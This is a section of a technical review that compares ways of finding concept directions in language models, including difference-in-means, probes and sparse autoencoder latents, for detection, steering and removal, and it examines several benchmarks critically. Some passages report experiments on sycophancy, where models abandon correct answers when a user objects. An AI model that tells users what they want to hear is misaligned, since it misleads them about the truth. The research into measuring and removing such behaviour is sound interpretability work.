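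Difference-in-means scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons that used true and false statements, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Its advantage was large in the 13B model (0.72 against 0.24 on average) and small in the 70B model (0.83 against 0.79).

Marks and Tegmark attribute the advantage to logistic regression's tendency to tilt away from other features that interfere with truth, as in the heartbeat example. For the same reason, their own method uses the discriminant to classify new examples like those it was trained on, and the difference in means to steer.

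The size of the step may also have contributed. Each direction was scaled so that adding it once moves its probe's output from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. For difference-in-means, that step is $\delta$. For a probe with unit direction $u$, the step has length $u^\top\delta$, so a probe with a cosine of 0.5 to $\delta$ gets a step half as long as $\delta$.

The last row of the table shows why successful steering may not establish that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark computed the direction in this row from nonfactual text whose final token was either probable or improbable. It steered the 13B model well, even though it did worse than chance as a truth probe on some datasets. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so the test could hardly distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction.

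*MURANO* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, reproduced one pair of the difference-in-means results. It obtained 0.88 for adding the direction and 0.98 for subtracting it, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. This confirms the calculation but doesn't extend it to new models.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) found a different ranking in a broader test, reported in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, which used 16 models and three datasets. They steered just before the answer in sentences such as "The city of Riga is in" and measured how much more the probability of the correct answer changed than that of a random one. Difference-in-means had the weakest standardised effect, 0.155, compared with 0.411 for TTPD and 0.439 for their own method. These numbers are not on the same scale as Marks and Tegmark's.

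The result does not show that classifiers work better, because TTPD is closely related to difference-in-means. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes TTPD as regressing the activations on truth and negation together and keeping the part due to truth. The datasets were almost evenly balanced between true and false statements and between plain and negated ones, so the two formulas should give similar vectors. Some other detail of the procedures probably explains much of the gap.

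### Accurate probes that do not steer

The choice of estimator sometimes hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions found by logistic regression and difference-in-means for compassion and honesty in two models. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94 in three cases and 0.80 in the fourth, where the two groups overlapped more.

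Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how a probe can go badly wrong. They studied linear regression on numerical targets, with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared length of the weights. Along each principal component of the activations, a probe trained on $n$ examples has the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}.$$

Suppose one component has covariance 1 and variance 2, and another has covariance 0.001, perhaps by chance, and variance 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second component, which hardly varies. Setting $\lambda/n$ to 0.1 changes the weights to 0.48 and 0.01.

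Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B. They replaced one person's value along the probe direction with another's and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the second person's. The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping values along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained directly on such swaps reduced it to 6.4.

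Testing on unseen people would have revealed the problem with the unpenalised probe in this case. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial language, an unpenalised probe predicted unseen data better than the penalised probe and still had almost no effect on the output.

A very large penalty would turn the probe into the counterpart of difference-in-means, as it does for classifiers. The best penalty for Llama was smaller than that, so the results don't favour either extreme. Emneby and colleagues also chose the penalty by its effect in interventions, so the better probe depended partly on causal data. Their theory doesn't cover logistic regression.

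Logistic regression probes have failed in similar ways. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering with a probe for errors that spread through a model's written reasoning had no more effect than steering with random directions. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering with hallucination probes corrected none of the errors in seven models. Correction is a demanding test, though, because a direction can indicate an error without containing the right answer.

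When steering works, controls can show that the effect depends on the vector's direction as well as its length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measured an average gain of 0.124 in the target behaviour from difference-in-means vectors. The gain was close to zero for random vectors of the same length, for vectors computed after shuffling the labels, and for vectors that disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the difference-in-means vectors did.

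### Removal separates the estimators

The April 2026 blog post *A necessity check for linear safety probes* tests difference-in-means and logistic regression directions for detection, steering and removal. The tests cover four model families and two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The post reports that every direction detected its behaviour on unseen data with an AUROC of at least 0.91 and could also be used for steering.

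Removing the difference-in-means direction reduced sycophancy in Llama-3, while removing the logistic regression direction had no clear effect. For refusal, removing neither direction worked in every family.

The post's text counts every direction as a successful detector, but its results table gives the difference-in-means direction in Mistral an AUROC of 0.49, which is chance level. If 0.49 is right, the failed removal in Mistral doesn't show that a direction can detect a concept without controlling it, because this direction didn't detect the concept.

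The post's author attributes the failures of difference-in-means to confounds that also vary a lot within each group. By this explanation, the estimated direction is part concept and part confound, and removing it deletes mostly the confound. The author also assumes that equal covariances make difference-in-means the best classifier, but in general they make the discriminant the best.

Example (a) shows when this can happen. The true astronomy direction was $(1,0)$, but formality made the estimate $(1,2)$. Suppose two activations differ only in astronomy, by $(1,0)$. Removing the estimated direction leaves a difference of $(0.8,-0.4)$, so 80 percent of the astronomy difference survives. If the activations also differ in formality as the training groups did, by $(1,2)$ in total, the removal eliminates the whole difference. The astronomy difference therefore survives only in text where astronomy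 and formality don't vary together as they did in the training groups.

To detect such confounds, the author finds the direction $p$ along which activations vary most within the groups, projects it out, and recomputes the difference in means. The check is the cosine similarity between the old and new versions. If $\hat\delta$ is the original direction scaled to length 1, this equals

$$\sqrt{1-(p^\top\hat\delta)^2}.$$

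The protocol keeps the original direction if its cosine with the new version is at least 0.80, and otherwise uses the new version. It therefore replaces the original when more than 36 percent of its squared length lies along $p$. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the cosine was 1.00.

The check works in example (a), where formality is the noisy dimension. The cosine is 0.45, and the new direction is exactly $(1,0)$. But if formality had a variance of 0.25 instead of 16, $p$ would be the astronomy axis. The cosine would then be 0.89, and the protocol would keep the confounded direction. The new direction would be even worse, because it would represent formality alone. So we can't tell from the cosine whether the noisiest direction is a confound or the concept itself.

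The author also chose the threshold on the same data used to evaluate it. No case had a cosine between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that gap would have made the same choices. Across 22 cases, the protocol reportedly found all 17 working directions and flagged the other five. Its last step is the removal test, so this result shows only that selecting by cosine found a working version whenever there was one. The author is least confident that the threshold will hold for other behaviours. The protocol also lacks a random-direction control like the one in amnesic probing.

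### Removal without steering, and the reverse

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) later found less support for difference-in-means in a Llama model. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, they studied sycophancy by testing whether models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They computed the direction by comparing cases where the model gave in with cases where it held firm on the same question. They then removed the direction at every layer and tested the effect on other questions.

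| Model | AUROC | Change in abandoned correct answers, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that better detection predicts a larger effect of removal. Three models are weak evidence for this, and the interval for the smallest model includes the effect found in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result is more certain because its interval excludes a drop of that size. It doesn't directly contradict the April result, which may involve a different version of Llama-3 and a different kind of sycophancy. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, about three-quarters of the behaviour remained after removal.

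Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, found that removal can succeed where steering fails. Jisun tested difference-in-means directions in three models for two aspects of empathy, showing an understanding of someone's feelings and responding with warmth. Both aspects were detectable in all three models. Adding the warmth direction in Qwen raised a classifier's score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is about 26 percent of the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The score rose by only 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma.

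Removing a direction lowered the matching score in only one case, the understanding direction in Gemma. Adding that direction had no measurable effect, but the classifier could have missed a small change. In a separate check, it couldn't reliably distinguish replies that were equally warm but showed different degrees of understanding.

A failed removal is also hard to interpret, because later layers may rebuild the signal, as the April post acknowledges. For example, when Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers of BERT, new probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Projecting a direction out at every layer, as Jisun and Aamir and Bin Adil did, stops the model from rebuilding the signal along that direction, but another direction could still carry the same information.

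Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer did no harm, and rebuilding can't explain this because no later layers could have restored them. But BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. When it had to predict masked words, removing phrase starts did the most damage at layers 5 and 7.

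## Benchmarks of difference-in-means against sparse autoencoder features

The experiments on truth, refusal and sycophancy each covered only a few concepts and mostly compared one direction fitted to labelled prompts with another. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such directions with sparse autoencoder latents on hundreds of concepts. The latents did worse than difference-in-means at both detection and steering. Several later papers dispute the steering result, mostly over how to choose a latent.

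### How AxBench works

AxBench starts from short descriptions of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes machine-written labels for autoencoder latents. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2: layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. Each concept is therefore paired with the one latent its label describes.

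Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive. In the positive examples, gpt-4o-mini answers a random instruction and works the concept into its answer. In the negative examples, which are shared across all concepts, Gemma answers an instruction normally. The test set has about 72 examples per concept and includes harder negatives, in which gpt-4o-mini uses a related word in another sense. For astronomy, that could be a passage about a film star.

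In the detection task, each method scores every token, and the researchers combine the token scores into one score per passage and then compute the AUROC. Difference-in-means scores a token by its projection onto the mean difference, while the autoencoder scores it by the latent's activation.

In the steering task, the researchers add a multiple of the mean difference, or of the latent's decoder vector, while Gemma answers ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how relevant it is to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean,

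$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the ratings is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores nothing. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths. For each concept they picked the best strength on five instructions and reported the score on five others.

### Detection and steering scores

The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
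|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on the positive examples. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the positive examples.

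The detection gap comes mostly from how the latent is chosen. When Wu and colleagues picked the latent that best separated the training examples, instead of the one with the matching label, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90 percent of the gap to difference-in-means. The dictionaries usually contained a good detector, but it wasn't the latent with the matching label.

Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The probe matched difference-in-means at detection but steered worse than the latents. Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns would suggest this, since a probe's weights can include directions that only cancel noise.

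Difference-in-means steers only slightly better than the sparse autoencoder latents. It scored higher in 59 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half, and in only 52 percent at layer 31 of the larger model. Both methods also have low average scores. If every successful answer scored 1.5, the difference-in-means average of 0.239 would mean that 16 percent of its answers succeeded, compared with 11 percent for the latents.

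### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute the poor steering with SAE latents to how researchers select them. A label based on the text that activates a latent describes the latent's input, but steering depends on its effect on the model's output. They measure a latent's input and output behavior separately.

Both measures start from the logit lens, which multiplies the latent's decoder vector by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Let $\ell$ be the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in $\ell$. For the output score, the researchers steer strongly with the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token in $\ell$ that the model now ranks highest. If that token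 has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

Computing the output score takes about one forward pass per latent and requires no examples of the concept, whereas Guo and colleagues' gradient-based selection requires prompts for a chosen output.

In Gemma 2, few latents scored highly on both measures. High input scores were common in early layers, and high output scores were common in late layers. One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Steering with a latent in layer 22 that has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero made the model write readable sentences about hair.

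Arad and colleagues then ran the AxBench steering task on the 9B model, keeping only concepts whose latent had an output score of at least 0.1. They report a two- to threefold improvement.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
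| Difference-in-means, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |

The claimed improvement compares the third row with the first, but part of that gain came before any filtering. This earlier rise accounts for 29 percent of the total gain at layer 20 and 75 percent at layer 31. Filtering multiplied the study's own unfiltered scores by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

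The unfiltered scores rose because the procedure changed. Arad and colleagues used a different judge, different instructions and a different rule for choosing the strength. They also averaged each rating over a concept's answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Averaging first can never lower the result and can raise it a lot. Suppose one answer is rated 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2. With AxBench's method, both answers score 0, so the average is 0. With averaging first, the ratings become 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. The scores for difference-in-means and LoRA come from the original procedure, so the table cannot show whether the filtered latents beat those methods.

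The filter also changes which concepts are included in the average. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so when the filter rejects a latent, it drops the concept rather than substituting a better latent. The filtered average therefore covers only concepts whose latents strongly affect particular words, and difference-in-means might do better on those concepts too.

### A rerun on the smaller model

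Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested the output-score filter under the original AxBench procedure, on 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and found no gain. They applied the filter to text they had already generated and scored, so the judge, instructions and steering strengths were the same with and without it.

They compared the output-score filter with their own, in which a language model reads a description of what activates each latent and what the latent promotes, then judges whether it would steer well. They measured each filter's average steering score while varying how many concepts it kept. Their filter scored 23 percent higher than no filter and 30.5 percent higher than the output-score filter, which implies that the output-score filter scored about 6 percent lower than no filter.

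Liu and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation, because the original result used a larger model and a different procedure. They did find that the procedure affects the score. On the same generated text, choosing strengths by Arad and colleagues' rule gave an average score of 0.105, compared with 0.140 under the AxBench rule.

Their other results support distinguishing what a latent responds to from what it promotes. They described both for 250 latents in Gemma-2-2B and kept the 215 for which both descriptions passed their tests. For 71 percent of these, the two meanings differed. One latent responds to tourism but promotes place names such as "Malibu" and "Puglia". Another responds to "progress" and promotes British words such as "whilst". The percentage is approximate, since two researchers who classified 40 latents agreed on the type of relation for only 70 percent of them. Still,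 such differences may explain why a judge looking for the labelled concept would often fail to find it in the steered text.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had given to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a latent fires. The latent "predicts" a tag if this share exceeds a threshold $\tau$. They then scored every pairing of a latent with a tag by a calibrated F1,

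$$\max_\tau\; \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count true positives, false positives and false negatives, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant that makes rare and common tags comparable. They set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1 percent of posts, each false positive then counts about ten times as much as a false negative, which favours latents that stay silent on other topics. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

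On the AxBench steering task with Gemma-2-9B, the latents from several forums scored about as high as the published LoRA results but lower than prompting. The claim in the paper's subtitle that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines is therefore too strong. The pipeline also failed to find latents that steered Llama-3.1-8B well.

In one of the better examples, a model steered with an "alcohol" latent was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. Other ratings look wrong. For example, the judge gave 0 for the concept when steering with a "cavalry" latent turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse.

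The gain over AxBench comes from selection and labelling rather than from better features. Jørgensen and Hansen used published dictionaries, and changing how many latents fire at once made little difference. Latents chosen by their pipeline steered better than random ones when both groups had their original Neuronpedia labels, even without the output-score step. That step added only a modest improvement, in line with Liu and colleagues' result. So choosing latents by correlation with good human labels helped steering here, unlike choosing them by correlation with AxBench's training examples.

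Jørgensen and Hansen also mention that they tuned the steering strength for each latent, and they describe AxBench as using one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues tuned it for each concept in AxBench too, so this can't explain the difference.

Part of the gain probably comes from easier concepts. Prompting, which doesn't use the latents, also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. The tags are often plain topics, such as baseball or China. The pipeline keeps only the best-matched pairs, so it never steers towards a tag for which the dictionary has no good latent.

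### Vectors built from firing rates

A researcher with labelled text can combine several latents instead of using one, but adding more of the top-ranked latents does not reliably improve results. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested existing methods on three tasks and found that none improved consistently as the number of latents grew. Past a certain point, latents with little or negative effect began to outweigh the useful ones.

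Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses the latents and their weights together. The method describes a set of texts by how often each latent fires on it. If latent $i$ fires with probability $p_A$ on the target texts and $p_B$ on the starting texts, the difference between the two sets is

$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A) + H(p_B)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

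This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average information that one reading of the latent gives about which set a text came from. A latent that fires on 80 percent of the texts in one set and 20 percent in the other gives 0.28 bits, while one that fires equally often on both gives none.

Morise then estimates how a steering vector $v$ would change the firing rates. The change for latent $i$ is roughly proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)\,e_i^\top v$, where $e_i$ is the encoder vector, so latents that fire almost always or almost never barely respond. At each step, the algorithm adds the latent that most reduces the total divergence from the target and recalculates the weights of those already chosen. The final vector is a weighted sum of decoder vectors.

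In the main test, a model wrote a discussion question on a given topic while being steered towards one of seven types, such as questions about causes or alternatives. Steering at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B produced the intended type 95 percent of the time on average. An earlier method, which ranks latents by their standardised difference in activation, reached 88 percent, and prompting reached 82 percent. At layer 20, the two steering methods were almost equal, at 86.5 and 85.8 percent.

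These figures are biased towards steering, because Morise reports the best result from many steering strengths tried on the test questions themselves. One question type, on which prompting scored only 26 percent, also lowers the prompting average. The comparison leaves out ordinary difference-in-means, although each type had at least 10,000 labelled examples from which to compute it. The results therefore show that firing rates can produce good steering vectors, but not that the dictionary improved on the mean difference.

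This kind of selection can differ considerably from choosing latents by meaning. In a separate test on harmful requests, only four of the ten most influential latents fired on text directly about safety or refusal. The others responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing".

### Probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison for detection. It uses 113 classification tasks, including whether a headline made the front page and whether a sentence is grammatical. The autoencoder probes were logistic regressions trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The other methods used the model's activations directly and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

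Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to a set of other probing methods improves test performance when the method for each task is chosen on validation data. They used this design because comparing the best of many autoencoder probes with a single rival would favour the autoencoders. With plenty of data, autoencoder probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them also gave no meaningful average gain when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and they usually did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

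A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all.

The choice of baseline matters as much here as in the steering tests. Autoencoder probes that used only the last token beat the other methods on 2.2 percent of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues instead used the strongest activation over all tokens, the figure rose to 19.6 percent on a sample of 60 datasets. It fell to 8.7 percent once the baseline probes could also use all the tokens.

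Their results also give little evidence that newer sparse autoencoders contain better features for detection. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, accuracy rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

*SAEBench* (2025) is the standard suite for comparing dictionaries with one another. It measures sparse probing, automatic labelling, feature absorption, unlearning and several kinds of intervention. The synthetic tests described earlier cast doubt on two of its ablation scores, and Chanin found problems with the same two on real models. Targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents gave one published dictionary an average score of 0.094, but two dictionaries scored once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 latents, both ablation scores fell as training went on, so a barely trained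 dictionary scored better than a fully trained one.

The most reliable score was sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, where a difference of 0.008 was enough to distinguish two sets of features. Interventions can also give stable scores. One part of RAVEL, the benchmark about cities, needed a difference of only 0.004. But when Chanin compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between them. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, so a modest improvement in the features could easily go unnoticed.

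### What the rankings depend on

AxBench generates its training and test examples from the same labels with the same models. Difference-in-means is fitted to 144 of these examples, so it picks up whatever gpt-4o-mini writes when prompted to include the concept. The sparse autoencoder is trained on unlabelled text, and AxBench then tests each latent against a description written by another model. If a latent fires only on telescopes but is labelled "astronomy", AxBench penalises it for not firing on passages about planets. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the autoencoders' low scores.

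A fairer steering test would give difference-in-means and sparse autoencoders the same labelled text and let the researcher choose latents by their effects on some of it. It would score both methods on the same concepts and count a concept without a usable latent as a failure for the autoencoder. Arad and colleagues drop such concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen don't compute a mean difference from their tagged posts. Their results show that some latents steer much better than the AxBench average, but not whether difference-in-means would still do better in a fairer test.

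The ranking may also change with model size, and current models are far larger than the two tested. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while difference-in-means averaged 0.24 on both.

In AxBench, a classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914 without any access to Gemma's activations. A method can therefore score highly by picking up regularities in the generated text, without finding the model's own concept direction. Kantamneni and colleagues found one such regularity in a dataset of human and AI writing, where a latent reached 0.82 mainly by firing on punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

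AxBench's training data have a similar weakness, since gpt-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones. Like the template in Bal's country prompts, this difference in authorship could add the same component to every concept's mean difference. Steering with any of these directions would then also push Gemma towards gpt-4o-mini's style, which the judge would not penalise. On the test set, the shared component would help to reject the negatives that Gemma wrote, but not the harder ones from gpt-4o-mini.

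Wu and colleagues have released difference-in-means directions for about 16,000 concepts, so other researchers can average them to check how large a component the directions share.

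## How causal tests can mislead

AxBench and its successors evaluate an intervention by the output it produces. But an intervention can produce the expected output through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text. It can also leave the output unchanged even though the model normally depends on the feature.

### Patching through an unused pathway

Patching along a direction copies one component of an activation from a source run into a base run. If the activations are $h'$ and $h$, and $d$ has length 1, the patched activation is

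$$h + \left(d^\top(h'-h)\right)d.$$

The direction chosen for a patch determines both the size and the direction of the change to the activation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that a patch can combine two unrelated directions. One is "causally disconnected", meaning it varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, and the other is "dormant", meaning it could affect the output but hardly varies on the prompts. Patching along either one alone doesn't change the output, but patching along their sum can, because the disconnected direction makes the change large and the dormant direction carries it to the output.

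Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and multiplies them by the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so it returns $x$. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden values differ by $(4,0,4)$, so the patch adds $(2,2,0)$ and the hidden values become $(3,2,1)$. The output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. Yet the third value, which normally carries the input to the output, hasn't changed.

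They found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the two-name task from the "keys" example. In this task, a sentence introduces two people and repeats the giver's name, and the model must name the recipient. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on the order of the two names through the residual stream and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and his co-authors looked for a name-order direction in that block and in the residual stream just after it. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 percent typically means that the preference reversed.

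| What the patch replaced | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 14% |

The MLP block has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on the output. The learned direction depended on these dimensions. The researchers also found a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is no evidence that the block learned anything about name order. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

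Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a large disconnected part. Their example is the third hidden value in the toy network, $(0,0,1)$, where the part of the direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that patching along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, and only 20 percent of the original effect, so the check would reject the right direction.

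That calculation leaves the vector at its reduced length, but copying the component along a direction requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling the vector to length 1, the output is exactly 5. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction $(1,1,0)$, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. We therefore can't use the toy network to tell whether the check works.

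Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP block changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that a 47 percent shift is large for one component, since three such components could reverse the answer. Both groups agree that directions like this will be common in MLP blocks. Patching can't rule out that the block contains two real signals that cancel. But the −8 percent result for the whole activation is more relevant to whether the block normally helps to communicate name order.

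### Parts with larger effects than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when patching along a learned direction $d$ can have a larger effect than patching the entire activation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $g$ the gradient of the output. To first order, patching along $d$ changes the output by $(g^\top d)(d^\top\Delta)$, while copying the whole activation changes it by $g^\top\Delta$. The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole activation, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together push the output the opposite way.

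For example, let $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $g = (1,1)$. Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$ has an effect of 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21. If $g$ is $(0,1)$ instead, copying the whole activation has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. The second case combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

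Training that rewards larger effects favours the halfway direction. If all pairs of prompts share one gradient direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the average change in the activation, the largest possible effect relative to the whole is

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the model's last state. At that angle, an effect can be 3.3 times as large as the whole.

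They also trained directions inside six small models with the usual objective, on 78 tasks. At 16,489 of 18,221 sites, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation. For example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B classified a movie review, copying the activation at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer 9 percent as far as replacing the entire review did, while the learned direction moved it 86 percent as far. Much of this excess effect came from changes in attention. Over all sites, holding the attention patterns fixed removed 58 percent of the excess but left 90 percent of the effect of copying whole activations.

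Testing on new prompts doesn't reliably expose this problem. On unseen templates for the two-name task, the learned directions still had larger effects than the whole state in all 13 cases at the last state. Changing the objective helps. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of rewarding larger effects, typically brought its effect at the last state within 3 percent of the target.

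The simplest remedy is to copy the whole activation at the same site and report that effect alongside the effect of patching only the direction. Difference-in-means is less exposed to the problem because it doesn't optimise the output. If the concept always changes activations along one direction, patching along the mean difference has the same first-order effect as copying the whole activation.

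A confound in the prompts could make the comparison unfair to a good direction by pushing the output the other way, which would make the whole look weak. To check this, Tanyel and Ayvaz used sentence pairs that changed only whether the subject was singular or plural. The excess was about as large as it was with pairs that also changed the noun.

### Activations outside their normal range

Moving an activation along a dormant direction takes it to values that ordinary text doesn't produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with those produced by mean-difference edits, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and distributed alignment search. All three methods also produced activations outside the natural distribution, although the autoencoder test didn't include steering.

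Even combining values from two real activations can create an unnatural one. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ and the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from the centre.

An unnatural activation can mislead a causal test only if later layers respond to the change. Suppose readings along our researcher's astronomy direction run from 0 to 8 in ordinary text, and a later neuron that promotes "telescope" responds only to readings above 12. Steering to 20 would make the model write "telescope" through a neuron that astronomy text never activates, and she would wrongly conclude that the direction normally promotes the word. The extreme value might also change some behaviour she isn't measuring.

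Grant and colleagues propose an additional training loss that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the loss reduced divergence from natural activations without making the interventions less accurate. It also penalises harmless divergence, and they describe it as an initial step. Our researcher can repeat the test on a direction she has already estimated, using strengths within the natural range. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

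### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can miss a feature that the model uses, because other components may compensate for its loss. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components in language models, which are normally dormant but become active when a researcher ablates an earlier component. This response is often called self-repair.

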